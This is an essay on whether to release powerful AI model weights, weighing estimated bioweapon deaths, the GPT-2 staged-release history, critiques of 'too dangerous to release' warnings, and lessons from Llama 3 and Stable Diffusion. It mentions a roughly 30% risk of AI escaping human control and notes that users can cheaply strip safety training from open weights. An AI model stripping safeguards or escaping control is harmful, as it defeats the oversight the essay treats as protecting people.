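*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, estimates the harm from publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that this would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published such models and hosted ones had good safeguards. The figure is an average over possible futures, most of which would have no such deaths.

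The estimate rests mainly on the assumptions that COVID killed about 30 million people and that these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID. The author called the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many people who are even slightly competent want to attempt such an attack.

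The author valued the lost lives and wider economic damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubted that ordinary benefits would be that large. Even so, the author thought publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Researchers outside the big companies could use the weights to study AI safety, and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. Both might reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control, a risk the author put at roughly 30%.

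This conclusion depends on that 30%, and the author said it probably would not hold if companies and governments were likely to handle later risks well. The author also declined to campaign for publishing such models, which would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit.

One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly studied small ones. If so, publishing the most capable models brings less benefit than the author assumed. Another pointed out that terrorists already had simpler ways to cause great damage and rarely used them. The author agreed that this substantially lowers the risk, but thought a few attempts would be enough to justify such a small probability. Astral Codex Ten notes that the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed nobody. The average could still be high, because almost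 all the expected deaths come from a few extreme cases.

A single developer that withheld its weights would prevent only part of this harm. If someone else published a similar model three months later, the delay would prevent about 25,000 expected deaths, at an estimated 100,000 a year. If that estimate is roughly right, preventing those deaths would still far outweigh the ordinary benefits of publishing three months sooner.

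Nobody could check the estimate by waiting a few years, because raising the yearly chance of a pandemic by a third of a percentage point would add only about one pandemic every 300 years on average. Investigators would probably notice such an attack, so the lack of any reports is good evidence that none has happened, but it is almost no evidence about the risk next year.

The estimate should not be applied to Llama 3.1 either, because nobody has shown that it gave amateurs significant help.

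### How the people involved judge GPT-2 now

In his 2024 essay, Clark wrote of OpenAI's predictions that "everything we listed here happened", though mostly much later and with far better systems. The harm had also been less serious than he expected. He concluded that people who understand a technology can foresee how others will misuse it, but are bad at judging when, how often and how severely.

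That is enough to support a general warning about text generators, which OpenAI said it was giving, but not to justify withholding a particular model. A nine-month delay helps only if the danger would arise within roughly that time.

The experience made Clark more cautious about regulation. He had come to oppose some popular proposals, such as requiring a licence to develop AI or making it harder to release large open models, because governments rarely give up powers. He still supported the GPT-2 announcement's recommendation that governments track what AI can do and how it affects society. He also admitted that strong regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected.

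OpenAI gave its own judgement in its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes its approach to GPT-2 as treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The company says it once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump, which would have made practising on weaker systems the only way to prepare. OpenAI now expects gradual progress, so it prefers to release each system and learn from how people use it.

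Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said the release was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current philosophy because it came in stages, with lessons shared at each one, and that no part of it had depended on expecting a sudden jump.

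Brundage is probably right about the motive. Clark recalls that he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2 and saw that anyone could build better models by making it larger, so their worry was about steady progress. But OpenAI is also right that practice was one of its aims, as Cameron told Shevlane. Brundage's description of a release in stages fits the months from May 2019 onwards better than February, when OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the larger models.

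OpenAI seems to have edited its account of GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quotes a version in which OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" and said it "didn't release the model". The current wording, "initially didn't release", is more accurate.

Brundage's larger complaint was that OpenAI seemed to be implying that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". He called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. thezvi agreed that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. He made a good case for a short delay, arguing that the point of releasing a model gradually is to test whether it is harmless while the developer can still stop.

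### Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm

Critics of Anthropic brought up GPT-2 again in 2026. In *The AI Mythos*, published by the media watchdog FAIR, Naureckas (2026) quoted the writer Brian Phillips, who described "too dangerous to release" as a move the AI industry had made before. The psychologist Gary Marcus went further in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. He pointed out that Clark and two other founders of Anthropic had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of repeating a routine of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

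But a later release does not prove that a warning was false. Anthropic had said from the start that it planned to release models of this class once it had suitable safeguards, and Fable 5 had them. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 had also been much milder than the headlines.

Marcus's argument about incentives is stronger, since a frightening announcement attracts attention and investment. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous. If a laboratory warns about every model, a model with a warning still has a one in ten chance of being dangerous. If it warns about all the dangerous models and a third of the harmless ones, then out of 100 models it gives 40 warnings, 10 of them correct, and a model with a warning has a one in four chance of being dangerous. Frequent false alarms therefore make a laboratory's warnings less useful without making its next model any safer.

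The sensible response is to rely less on the announcement and more on evidence that outsiders can check. Interconnects found the threat to computer systems "far more tangible" than the risks behind the alarm over GPT-2 and GPT-4, even though it criticised the fear of open models and noted that those earlier alarms had passed. It wanted independent measurements of what Mythos could do and how much Project Glasswing had helped defenders.

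### Whether GPT-2 was useful practice

Others see GPT-2 as a useful rehearsal, as OpenAI had hoped. In August 2019 Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that it had been "a useful experiment", because the discussions had revealed many difficult details in deciding when and how to publish risky research.

If the staged release of GPT-2 was good practice, later developers should have behaved differently because of it. A few did in 2019, when they held back or reviewed their own models, but there is little evidence that it influenced developers after that. According to The Decoder, staged release did not catch on, and the industry instead began to test models, add safeguards and then release them. Developers might well have done this without GPT-2, since they were selling much more capable products to the public. Meta published Llama 3.1 without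 setting a threshold in advance.

The best evidence of a lasting effect is that several people who worked on the GPT-2 release later founded Anthropic, which made safety policies and detailed test reports central to its work. Marcus cites the same people as evidence of a publicity routine. Their careers fit both explanations, so they are little evidence for one over the other.

Practice also does harm if the public mistakes it for a false alarm. Marcus was still citing GPT-2 against Anthropic seven years later, when the evidence of danger was much better. OpenAI could have reduced this harm by telling the public more plainly in February 2019 that it was partly rehearsing. The person who made the biological weapons estimate was also unconvinced by the idea of opposing fairly harmless releases to set a precedent, because it means starting large fights for a small and doubtful gain.

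### What two weak models can reveal about a strong one

The outcomes of releasing GPT-2 and Llama 3 are poor evidence that stronger models would be safe to release. The known harm from both models was small partly because people still had to do the hardest work. Someone who used them to write propaganda still had to find readers, and in Meta's tests Llama 3 could not break into a computer by itself.

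By contrast, open image generators caused clear harm without being especially powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for Princeton Engineering that people had widely used versions of one such generator, Stable Diffusion, to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to such pictures and found a considerable marginal risk. Making the pictures had previously been the difficult part, but the software could run on a phone or laptop, and a model fine-tuned on a particular person made the task easy for people without skills.

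A strong model could do the same for hacking by finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it. In April 2026 Interconnects roughly estimated that running an open model as large as Mythos might take 100 high-end processors and cost $10,000 a day. That cost would deter a teenager but not an organised criminal group, and it would offer no protection if a smaller model became equally good at hacking.

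Some lessons from GPT-2 and Llama 3 should still apply to stronger models, because they depend on how people handle weights and not on what the model can do. Developers cannot recall weights, users can cheaply remove safety training, and careful criminals can avoid detection. A rival may also publish a similar model within months. These facts mattered little for GPT-2 and Llama 3 because the models were not very dangerous.

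Releasing models and learning from each one works best when each differs only slightly from the last. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that developers should release models often, with minor changes each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would change so gradually. thezvi thought several models since GPT-2 had already been sudden jumps in ability. He supported gradual release only if developers used it partly to decide when to stop, and thought they could be bolder with hosted models, which they could still withdraw.

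The record of GPT-2 and Llama 3 therefore can't show whether the employees in Mills' report are right to fear their companies' unreleased models. Better evidence would come from testing those models without their safeguards and with the tools an attacker would use, and comparing the results with limits set in advance.
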